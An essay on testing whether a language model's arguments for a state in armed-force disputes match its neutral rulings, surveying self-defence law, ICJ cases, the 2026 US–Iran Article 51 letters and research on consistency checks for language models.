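# Testing whether an AI model's arguments for a state match its neutral rulings on armed force

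## What the test asks, and the law on armed force it uses

Given the facts of a military strike, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can write the legal case for the state that launched it. If told to act as a neutral court, it can also rule on whether the strike was lawful. Comparing the argument with the ruling is one way to examine a model's legal reasoning in a field where nobody can look up the right answer.

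When a model argues for a state, it may concede, dispute or omit weaknesses, meaning points of fact or law that count against that state. The comparison tests whether the weaknesses it conceded or omitted are the points that decide the case when the model rules, and whether the ruling changes with the side the model argued beforehand.

Suppose a model argues that State A could lawfully bomb a militia's camp in State B, but leaves out that A never asked B to deal with the militia. When asked in a new conversation to rule on the same facts, the model rules against A for exactly that reason. If the model also rules for whichever state it has just argued for, its rulings depend on which side it argued.

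Concession consistency is agreement between how the model treats the weaknesses in a state's case when arguing for it and the grounds of its neutral ruling. Carry-over is a change in the ruling caused by which side the model argued beforehand.

No published study appears to have run this test, at least among preprints since June 2025. The closest is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), in which four advocate models wrote 1,200 arguments, for both sides of 15 disputes, and a judge model weighed them. The study examines whether one advocate sways the judge more than another because it finds a point the other missed or because it puts the same point better. It does not show whether an advocate model would base its own ruling on the points it had played down.

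*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) examines something closer to the model's own view. Models debated for and against what the researchers call their prior beliefs. They were more persuasive when arguing in line with those beliefs, but a judge comparing arguments in pairs rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A well-made brief is therefore poor evidence of what the model would decide, so the test also needs the model's ruling.

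### The rules on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or political independence. The accepted legal grounds for using force abroad are authorisation by the UN Security Council, the consent of the state on whose territory the force is used, and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Collective self-defence means helping another state that is under attack. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help.

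Whether a state may use force in self-defence depends largely on what counts as an "armed attack". In *Nicaragua* the Court limited the term to the gravest uses of force, judged by scale and effects. It held that arming or supplying rebels in another country is not an armed attack, though it may be unlawful on other grounds. The United States has long taken the wider view that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. States also argue that a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack. The Court has considered incidents together in this way but has not yet found in any case that they met the threshold.

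The target state must also be responsible for whoever carried out the attack, a requirement called attribution. A state is responsible for its own forces, and for a private armed group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* the Court required "effective control" of the particular operations. In *Tadić* (1999) the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" of an organised group. A foreign state that funds, arms and trains a group and helps to plan its operations can have overall control of the group without having effective control of the particular operations.

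Even a state that has suffered an armed attack may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only when peaceful alternatives, such as diplomacy, are unavailable or exhausted. Proportionality limits the response to what defence requires, though lawyers differ on whether to measure it against the attack suffered or against the force needed to stop the attacker. In 1988 a mine badly damaged an American warship in the Gulf, killing nobody, and the United States responded with an operation that destroyed two Iranian oil platforms and several vessels. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003), the Court found that response disproportionate and was not satisfied that Iran had laid the mine.

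States disagree about whether they may use force in self-defence before an attack happens. Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and some states hold that the right begins only then. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, and cite the *Caroline* case of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The standard from the diplomatic letters that followed, quoted by the campaign group DAWN (2026), allows force only when the need for it is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate.

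Preventive self-defence, which is force against a danger that may develop later, has much less support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who has worked for the US government, recalls the American reasoning at the time that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another does not by itself justify force.

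Foreign troops do not violate a state's rights if its government has consented to their presence and they stay within the terms of that consent. The government can withdraw its consent. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the International Court of Justice found that Congo had done this by August 1998, so Uganda then needed another legal basis for its operations.

Finally, a state acting in self-defence must immediately report its measures to the Security Council, which governments do in "Article 51 letters". Failing to report does not make lawful force unlawful, but in *Nicaragua* the Court treated it as a sign that the state may not have believed its own claim of self-defence.

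The hardest disagreement is over armed groups that operate from the territory of a state that does not control them. On the older reading, using force against such a group violates the host state's territory unless the host is responsible for the group's attacks. On the newer reading, the state that was attacked may strike the group if the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. *Analysing Iranian and Pakistani Airstrikes under International Law*, from the Pakistani research society RSIL, cites the law professor Ashley Deeks for the claim that state practice supports this doctrine. It objects that the practice is not widespread enough to make law. It also notes that Iran and Pakistan have each used the doctrine's language against the other.

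Pakistan's 2026 air strikes on the Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), a militant group, raise the same issue. According to VOA's *Pakistan defends attacks on Afghanistan, denies civilian casualties* (2026), Pakistan calls the strikes self-defence against militants it says the Afghan Taliban shelter. The Taliban call the strikes aggression and deny sheltering anyone. A UN report of August 2026 contradicts the Taliban's denial. This supports Pakistan's factual claim, but it does not settle how much support makes the Taliban responsible for an attack, or whether Pakistan's self-defence claim requires them to be responsible.

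### Why there is often no agreed answer

Courts have decided few cases on armed force, so answers about it are harder to check than answers about contract law. The ICJ hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, through a general declaration, a treaty clause or an agreement for that one case. All 193 UN members belong to the Court, as AP noted in April 2026, but not all of them automatically recognise its jurisdiction. The United States gave notice in 1985 that it was withdrawing its general acceptance, while Nicaragua's case against it was still running.

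Many claims therefore end before the Court decides whether the force was lawful. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states in 1999 for bombing it, and the Court disposed of all ten cases without deciding that question. The Court could decide *Oil Platforms* because a 1955 treaty of amity between Iran and the United States had a jurisdiction clause. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty, so Iran cannot use it to sue over the 2026 war. The Security Council is no substitute, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution condemning its own conduct.

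When the Court does rule, it tends to decide only what the case requires. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the parties disagreed about whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. The Court found that it did not need to answer that question, which is still open two decades later.

States' conduct does not neatly fill the gap either. Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, and governments claim self-defence for nearly every use of force. Opinio Juris' *The Expansionist Approach of Self-defence has Undermined International Law* (2026) argues that they invoke it so often and so loosely that the term is losing its legal meaning. Even if that goes too far, the practice is hard to interpret. Counting each claim as support for a wide right makes the law more permissive as states invoke it, while counting other states'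 protests as well leaves the practice divided.

Some answers are still better than others. Hardly any government defends an openly preventive war, and a model that endorsed one without argument would make a recognisable mistake. But two competent lawyers can disagree about how serious force must be to count as an armed attack, or whether a state may strike a militia in another country. On such questions, a grader with an answer key would mostly measure agreement with whoever wrote the key. A consistency test avoids this by comparing the model's arguments for a state with its own neutral rulings.

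### Two claims of self-defence in one war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) to the president of the Security Council, Ambassador Michael Waltz claimed individual self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel. He described the strikes as the latest stage of an armed conflict that was already under way and had been reported to the Council in June 2025. He cited Iran's proxies, naming Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, and more than 100 attacks on Americans in Syria and Iraq between 2021 and 2024. He argued that any judgment of imminence must consider decades of hostile conduct and the danger of Iranian missiles and nuclear weapons. He wrote that diplomacy had failed because Iran would not negotiate in good faith.

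Iran told the Council the opposite in a March letter, printed in Mehr News' *Iran’s defensive op. target only origin of aggression* (2026). Ambassador Amir Saeed Iravani called the attack, which killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, a joint act of aggression. He wrote that Iran's operations against American bases in the region were necessary and proportionate self-defence, and would continue until the aggression stopped or the Council determined who the aggressors were. He justified striking bases in third countries by citing the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers a state that lets another use its territory for an attack.

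The American claim is open to challenge on several of the points above. According to Just Security, the letter identifies no armed attack by Iran on Israel and does not explain how the proxies' attacks legally count as Iran's. On imminence, Just Security cites the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". On necessity, the Omani mediators had said shortly before the attack that talks would continue the following week.

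The argument that the conflict was still continuing would help Washington most, because a state still lawfully defending itself needs no new armed attack to justify using force. It draws on the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who held that a war of self-defence may go on until the enemy is no longer an effective threat. Just Security argues that this confuses the law on how to fight with the law on when a state may start fighting, and that the US defence secretary had announced a ceasefire in June 2025. The ceasefire is a problem for the argument under either theory. However, the critique argues for one reading of the law, and a court would want to see the intelligence, which neither side has published.

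Iran's claim also has weaknesses. If the February attack was unlawful, Iran could defend itself against the attackers, but its missiles also landed in states that deny being attackers. According to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Qatar and its neighbours in Resolution 2817, which 136 countries co-sponsored, and affirmed Qatar's right to respond. Iran would have to show that each of these states let its territory be used for the February attack, and that Iran's strikes were limited to that threat.

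The same exchange took place again in June, when Israel invoked Article 51 against Iranian strikes of 7 June. Iran answered, in a letter carried by Mehr News' *Iran taken lawful steps in self-defense against aggression* (2026), that the strikes were self-defence against breaches of the April ceasefire. Which state counts as the defender depends on which act is treated as the start of the fighting.

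### The advocate and the tribunal

Both ambassadors wrote as advocates. An advocate's duty is to make the best honest case for one side, which includes choosing what to stress and in what order. The advocate may concede a bad point to save a better one, or accept it only for the sake of argument. Bar rules commonly forbid misleading the court, and the American model rules require a lawyer to disclose binding authority against the client that the other side has missed, though no single code of conduct binds counsel before the ICJ. Still, nobody expects an advocate to volunteer every doubt, and doing so would make for a bad brief.

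A tribunal owes the same care to both sides. It must address the points that decide the outcome, whether or not the parties dwelt on them, determine who had to prove what, and give reasons. If it were considering Waltz's letter, it would have to ask which armed attack the United States was responding to before considering any of the grievances going back to 1979. So a difference in emphasis between a model's brief and its ruling doesn't prove anything on its own.

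Lawyers have ordinary reasons to ask one model both to argue for a state and to judge the state's use of force neutrally. International lawyers can use language models to find and interpret rules, draft texts, assess whether a particular act was lawful, and summarise a large record for a court. A ministry with one licensed system will use it both for the first draft of the state's argument and for a first guess at how judges will receive it. Preparation for a hearing already mixes the roles. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), models play individual US Supreme Court justices and question the advocate. Opposing governments may also use the same model, as may the clerk who summarises their pleadings.

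AI models are known to handle evidence poorly in this field. Chatbots of early 2025 could state correctly when a state is legally responsible for an armed group's actions, but then cite documents that had nothing on the subject. Supplying the same facts and legal texts in advance for both roles reduces this problem, but it doesn't address the effect of asking for advocacy first and a neutral view afterwards. A government lawyer who drafts an Article 51 letter with a model, then asks in the same conversation how the ICJ would rule, may get the ministry's own arguments back and mistake them for a forecast.

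## Checking a model for consistency when the right answer is unknown

Without an answer key, a tester can still catch mistakes by comparing answers that depend on one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament. If the model puts that chance at only 40%, the tester knows before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

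The tester picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers. Whenever P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the true answers, whatever those are. The model f is consistent with respect to the pair if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the World Cup example, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". A person must be able to check P and Q but does not need to know the right answers. One counterexample proves a model inconsistent, but for most rules it is hard to prove that none exists.

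An inconsistency between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. An obvious repair is to set both at 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the repair improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the repair makes it less accurate. Likewise, if a model rules for State A on one description of a strike and against it on an equivalent description, at least one ruling is mistaken, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

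Fluri and his co-authors assume that a true answer exists even if nobody knows it. That is sometimes doubtful for the law on armed force, but the method still works if every defensible answer satisfies Q. Two lawyers who disagree about how serious an armed attack must be should still agree that swapping the names of State A and State B throughout the facts cannot change which side wins.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, in a report now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). It addresses the oracle problem, which is that testers often have no way to tell whether a given output is correct. So they check how the output changes when they change the input. In one example from the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), replacing a word with a synonym should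 not change whether a program labels a text as positive or negative.

Once a tester has defined such a relation, a computer can generate any number of tests from it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. *LGMT* (2026) derives its relations from formal logic, so each rewritten problem provably has the same answer as the original. The six models in that study still gave inconsistent answers, especially when the rewriting changed the symbols or the conclusion.

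### Hard and soft rules

Every violation of a hard rule is an error because the rule always holds, whereas a soft rule usually holds, so a violation is a reason to look more closely. Fluri and colleagues mainly used hard rules, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that they could be sure each one was real. They note that testers can also use soft rules and have a person check the violations.

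Telling whether a rule is hard can be difficult in practice. "Rewording a question should not change the answer" is hard only if the new wording means exactly the same thing. The researchers checked their paraphrases by hand and conceded that they may have missed some that changed the meaning. This is a bigger problem in law, where a seemingly harmless rewording can change the legal question. Self-defence requires an armed attack, so if "a border incident" is rewritten as "a border attack", a model that changes its ruling might be responding to a real legal difference.

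Some legal rules are strict as a matter of law, not logic. For example, an attack that kills 50 people cannot be less of an armed attack than one that kills 5 if nothing else differs. Other rules clearly allow exceptions. A state that never reported its operation to the Security Council will often have a weak claim of self-defence, because the Court has treated silence as a sign that the state doubted its own claim, but the claim may still succeed.

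Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that batch, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A rule that links a model's concessions as an advocate to its rulings as a tribunal therefore needs its own justification. Research on forecasting offers little help here because it has concentrated on the laws of probability, which are hard rules. Yuan and colleagues leave "soft" relationships between forecasts to future work.

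### The 2023 experiments

Fluri and his co-authors began with chess, where programs already play better than any human. If White and Black swap positions and everything else stays the same, the player to move has the same chances as before. After this swap, the evaluation by the program Leela Chess Zero changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns also leaves the chances unchanged, but the evaluation moved by that much in about a fifth of 200,000 positions. A program that plays very well overall can therefore still make individual judgments that a beginner could recognise as wrong.

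They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, then the leading OpenAI models, to forecast future events. The negation check used 175 pairs of opposite questions, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The paraphrase check used 104 questions, each in several wordings. For the third check, based on Bayes' rule, the researchers wrote 51 sets of questions about two events, A and B. The probability of B multiplied by the probability of A given B should equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, because both products are the probability that A and B both happen.

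The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the negation pairs, 12.5% of the paraphrase questions and 58.8% of the Bayes sets. The Bayes figure is higher partly because the cut-off is stricter. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so any gap above 0.04 counts as strong, while a negation pair has to be off by more than 0.2. GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5-turbo in the negation check, where the older model's rate of strong violations was 52.6%, but much less in the Bayes check, where it was 68.6%.

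When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase check. Random variation in legal rulings needs to be measured separately.

Newer models do much better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it covers on two of these checks, one of which tests whether a model gives Bitcoin a lower probability of reaching a higher price threshold than a lower one. The 2023 failure rates are therefore out of date, though current models still fail harder checks.

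#### Human rights and bail

The first of two legal experiments used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model was a version of BERT, an older language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Given the list of facts in a case, it estimated the likelihood that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers took 500 cases, reworded one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

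The model was very consistent when a random fact was reworded. Its decision flipped only where its original estimate had been close to 50%. Rewording the fact the model had weighted most heavily flipped the decision in half of the cases where it had originally found no violation. Flips from violation to no violation occurred in only 7% of cases.

This is the most useful of the 2023 results for a test on armed force. Most facts in a long file hardly affect the ruling, so a tester who rewords facts at random may wrongly conclude that a model's rulings are stable. The tester needs to change the facts that the ruling depends on. Fluri and his co-authors could find those facts by measuring how strongly the model's final attention layer weighted each one. Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually can't see inside the model and has to work out which facts matter from its answers.

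The second experiment asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. For each suspect, the researchers wrote ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, for instance by changing the number of earlier crimes or turning a misdemeanour into a felony. They kept the suspect's demographic details the same. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but changed that decision when the researchers made the record worse.

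We can tell that something went wrong in those 78 cases without knowing who deserved bail. The researchers suggest that the model was fairly consistent because each record had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. A dispute over an air strike, with pages of contested facts, is closer to the human rights cases, so the low rate is less reassuring for such disputes.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) applies a similar design to sentencing under Chinese criminal law. It changes one attribute at a time, such as the defendant's gender or the level of the court, while keeping the facts of the crime the same, and compares the sentences.

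#### Improving one kind of consistency

Fluri and his co-authors also tried to make the models more consistent by changing the instructions. For negation, they told the model to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. For paraphrase, they told it to restate the question in a standard form and answer that version. GPT-4's rates of strong violations were as follows:

| Check | Original instructions | Negation instructions | Paraphrase instructions |
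|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Paraphrase | 12.5% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

The negation instructions worked only for negation, and the paraphrase instructions didn't work even for paraphrase. This suggests that improvement on one check doesn't reliably carry over to the others. The evidence is too weak to show that fixing one check damages the others, because the rise from 12.5% to 17.3% is only five more questions out of 104, and the negation instructions lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's rate on the Bayes check.

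In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The program improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. Training may improve consistency more broadly than such adjustments. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast better reduced its overall inconsistency by 15% on one measure, although its consistency on negation got worse.

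A model that passes a test of whether its arguments for a state match its neutral rulings, after being told to keep the two consistent, has shown only that it can follow that instruction.

### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

A consistency test would be more useful if consistent models also tended to be right. Forecasting offers a way to check, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They measured inconsistency partly by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For example, if a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both and make money whatever happens.

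They compared the size of the violations with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A positive correlation therefore means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlation on the betting measure was 0.62 for questions from prediction markets and 0.49 for questions written from news articles. On a second, statistical measure, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

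The individual checks varied widely in how well they tracked accuracy. One tests whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both. On the betting measure, it had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate. A check that requires a model to combine several judgments seems to be more informative than one that only turns a question around. These results can't show whether that carries over to law, but if it does, a check linking a model's findings on attribution and necessity to its final ruling would be more informative than one that rewords the facts.

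Paleka and his co-authors point out that part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both measures. They also tested a limited set of forecasters and left out any that did worse than answering 50% to every question.

The closest recent successor, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 14 questions about a stock's next-day return for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. Ranking the models by consistency and by accuracy gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the least consistent model was about a hundred times worse on consistency than the most consistent one, while accuracy differed very little, with all Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The study covers only stock returns.

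Two of their other results, both for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, bear on how to run a legal test. First, asking all 14 questions in one query removed nearly all the inconsistency, presumably because the model could make its answers fit together. A model asked to write a brief and a ruling in one conversation could do the same, so a match between them would mean little. Second, irrelevant remarks made the model less consistent. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a measurable effect, and the worst remarks increased inconsistency about tenfold. An earlier brief could therefore change a ruling too, since it is far more relevant to the ruling than a phone battery is to a share price.

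Outside forecasting, more consistent models are not always more accurate. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), larger models that answered reworded questions more consistently tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.79), but smaller models that did so tended to be less accurate (−0.51). In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on every set of medical questions and also the least accurate, with between 33.0% and 43.5% correct.

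These comparisons are between models, but a lawyer with one model and one case wants to know whether a ruling is more likely to be right if the model keeps giving it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) addresses this by asking models the same questions repeatedly. Models were more likely to be correct on questions they answered consistently, but the correlation between consistency and correctness never exceeded 0.6. On one set of difficult questions, a small model was wrong on half of the questions it answered the same way at least 80% of the time.

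Consistency can be a worse guide to correctness on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that four models were all correct more often on tasks they approached the same way each time. On the hardest tasks, however, three of the four were correct less often on the tasks they approached consistently. Disputed questions about armed force are probably more like these hard tasks.

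### The objection that a model can be consistently wrong

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, and fails only the three that require it to add or multiply particular probabilities.

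The legal equivalent is a model that treats every border clash as an armed attack. As an advocate for State A, it wouldn't count a clash's small scale as a weakness in A's case. As the tribunal, it would rule that A could defend itself. The brief and the ruling would agree, but both would contradict *Nicaragua*.

Self-consistent errors are common, and larger models don't necessarily make fewer of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models of different sizes questions on science and general knowledge. They counted an error as self-consistent when a model's standard answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were as common or slightly more so. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples worked well on the errors that varied,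 but did about as well as chance on the self-consistent ones.

This objection rules out treating a pass as evidence that the model has the law right. It is a weaker argument against using the test at all, for two reasons.

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time, but asking a linked question may, if the model's answer to that one is sound and conflicts with the mistake. For example, a model might always say that a small clash is an armed attack, yet rule that a slightly larger one isn't when the facts name different states. Comparing the answers with another model's can also help. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Those were factual questions, though, and two models trained on the same legal commentary may share more of their mistakes.

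The second reason is that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Fluri and colleagues present their method as a way to find errors, and say that finding none doesn't mean there are none. A failure on a hard rule proves that at least one answer is wrong. A lawyer who learns that a model's ruling depends on which state's name comes first has a good reason not to rely on it, whatever the correct ruling is.

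Passing a consistency check proves more in probability theory than in law. Andrews relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct bets against it that are certain to win. A model that passes this check on a set of answers can't fail any other test of coherence on those answers. But Andrews warns that "coherence is not enough", because coherent probabilities could still be badly wrong. Legal argument has no comparable theorem, so a model that passes one legal check may fail another.

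When a model gives inconsistent answers, its stated reasons can help show which one to distrust. Yuan and colleagues first asked a language model, without special training, to reconcile conflicting forecasts from GPT-5.1. The results were perfectly consistent but about 4% less accurate by Brier score. They then trained a small model to read the forecasts along with the reasoning behind them, which removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved accuracy by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. A lawyer who finds a conflict between a model's brief and its reasoned ruling can likewise check the reasons in each to see which one misread a fact or misstated a rule.

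## Conceding, contesting and avoiding a weakness

In the earlier example, State A bombed a militia's camp in State B without first asking B to act against the militia. The missing request is a weakness in A's case because force in self-defence must be necessary, and B might have dealt with the militia itself. A model arguing for A could handle this weakness in five ways.

| Treatment | What the advocate does | Example |
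|---|---|---|
| Outright concession | Accepts the weakness | "A should have asked B to act first, and regrets that it did not." |
| Concession for the sake of argument | Accepts the weakness for one argument only, to show that A would still win | "Even if A had to ask first, B had no troops within reach of the camp." |
| Contesting | Raises the weakness and argues against it | "A did not have to ask first, because a request would have warned the militia." |
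| Avoidance | Leaves out or talks around a weakness that the model can recognise | "A turned to force only after years of patience." |
| Oversight | Leaves out a weakness that the model does not name even when asked for weaknesses | "A turned to force only after years of patience." |

The last two examples are the same sentence because nobody can tell avoidance from oversight by reading the brief.

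### Telling avoidance from oversight

To find out whether the model avoided a weakness or overlooked it, the tester starts a new conversation that contains nothing the model wrote earlier, gives it the same facts and legal texts, and asks it to list the weaknesses in A's case. If the brief didn't mention the missing request, the model avoided the point if it names the request in this list and overlooked it if it doesn't.

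The tester should use an open question to ask the model for a list of weaknesses. A leading question such as "Was it a problem that A never asked B to act?" gives the answer away, and most models would agree. The tester should also ask several times, since a model may include a weakness in one list and omit it from the next. One workable rule is to ask ten times and count a weakness as recognised if it appears in at least eight lists, overlooked if it appears in no more than two, and unresolved otherwise. Nobody has calibrated these cut-offs, so the tester should fix them in advance and check whether other cut-offs would change the result.

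A model asked for weaknesses will produce some whether or not the case has any. A second version of the file, in which A did ask B and B refused, helps detect this. If the model still lists A's failure to ask as a weakness, it is repeating a standard objection to such strikes instead of using the facts in the file.

Even a clear result shows only that the model can recognise the weakness. It doesn't show that the model had the weakness in mind when it wrote the brief, or left it out on purpose. A tight word limit could also explain an omission, so the advocate needs enough room to cover every point on the issue list.

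### Concessions as commitments

Philosophers of argument can describe what speakers take on when they concede something by giving each speaker a commitment store, a running record of the statements that the speaker must stand by or openly withdraw. Commitment stores are part of what the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, who studied them in *Fallacies* (1970), called dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) describes a dialectical system as a regulated dialogue in which participants speak in turn under a set of rules. In one of Hamblin's systems, a statement also enters the listener's store unless the listener objects or declines to commit in the next turn.

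Speakers are committed to what they have said whether or not they believe it. This makes the idea of commitment useful for testing a language model, because the tester can record what the model accepted when acting as an advocate without deciding whether the model believes anything.

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe distinguish assertions from concessions. Someone who asserts a statement must defend it if challenged. Someone who concedes it lets the other side use it as a premise, but doesn't have to prove it. For example, A's advocate needs evidence to assert that B sheltered the militia, but can concede without evidence that B's army was weak, which B can then use in its own argument. Walton and Krabbe also recognise "dark-side" commitments, which a speaker has never stated and others have to infer.

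Krabbe (2001) argues in *The problem of retraction in critical discussion* that whether a speaker may take back a concession depends on the kind of dialogue. A model that stops arguing for state A and starts judging the case has moved to a different kind of dialogue. The concessions it made as an advocate therefore don't bind it when it acts as the tribunal, and commitment theory alone can't show that the brief and the ruling ought to match.

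Advocates often concede points for tactical reasons. Admitting an obvious weakness makes the rest of the argument more believable and denies the opponent the chance to expose it. An "even if" argument lets the judges find for the state after rejecting its main argument.

The safest point for a state to concede is one that its claim does not depend on. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (*Congo v. Uganda*), which the International Court of Justice decided in 2005, Congo acknowledged that Ugandan troops had at first been on its territory with its consent. Congo said that it had withdrawn this consent in late July 1998, and it was suing only over events from August, so it gave up no part of its claim.

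A skilled advocate concedes minor points and contests the ones that could lose the case, so a concession is poor evidence that the advocate thinks a weakness is serious. If a model does the same, the weaknesses it contests may be closer to the grounds of its neutral ruling than the ones it concedes.

### The duty of candour

Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, which limits what they may leave out. Rule 3.3 of the American model rules requires lawyers to disclose binding authority against their client, but it imposes no general duty to volunteer damaging facts, because the other side is there to find them.

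It is therefore usually legitimate for an advocate to leave out an unhelpful fact, but this may not extend to an unhelpful precedent. The distinction is less sharp before the International Court of Justice, because under Article 59 of its Statute a judgment binds only the parties to that case, so no earlier judgment is binding authority in the American sense. But a brief arguing that supplying weapons to rebels is an armed attack, without mentioning that *Nicaragua* held the opposite, would still mislead a reader who didn't know the case.

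Rule 3.3 is stricter when a lawyer asks a judge for an order without the opponent present. The lawyer must then disclose all the material facts, including the damaging ones. An official who asks a model for a brief is in a similar position to that judge, because no opposing counsel will point out what the model omitted. The rule doesn't bind a model, but the reason for it also explains why an omission that would be harmless with opposing counsel present can mislead a ministry.

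The tester should tell the model to argue as well as it can without misstating the facts or the law. Otherwise, a model that invents a request to B will seem to have contested the weakness.

### How the Court treats admissions

The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* (*Military and Paramilitary Activities*) sets out how the Court treats statements that hurt the state making them. The United States had withdrawn from the case, and much of the conduct at issue was secret, so the judges relied heavily on what officials had said in public.

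The Court gave particular weight to senior officials' statements acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state, and said that such statements could count as a form of admission. It reasoned that a minister whose country is in a lawsuit over armed conflict will probably avoid saying anything that could harm its case. It therefore kept the parts of ministers' evidence that went against their own state or that nobody disputed, and treated the rest "with great reserve". It also considered where a statement had appeared and whether it was a translation.

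A court can treat even a refusal to answer as an admission. In October 1983, nine days after an attack on oil tanks in the Nicaraguan port of Corinto, a reporter asked President Reagan whether it was proper for the CIA to help plan such attacks. He declined to comment on any connection. The International Court of Justice read this, in context, as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, but not necessarily that its personnel took part directly.

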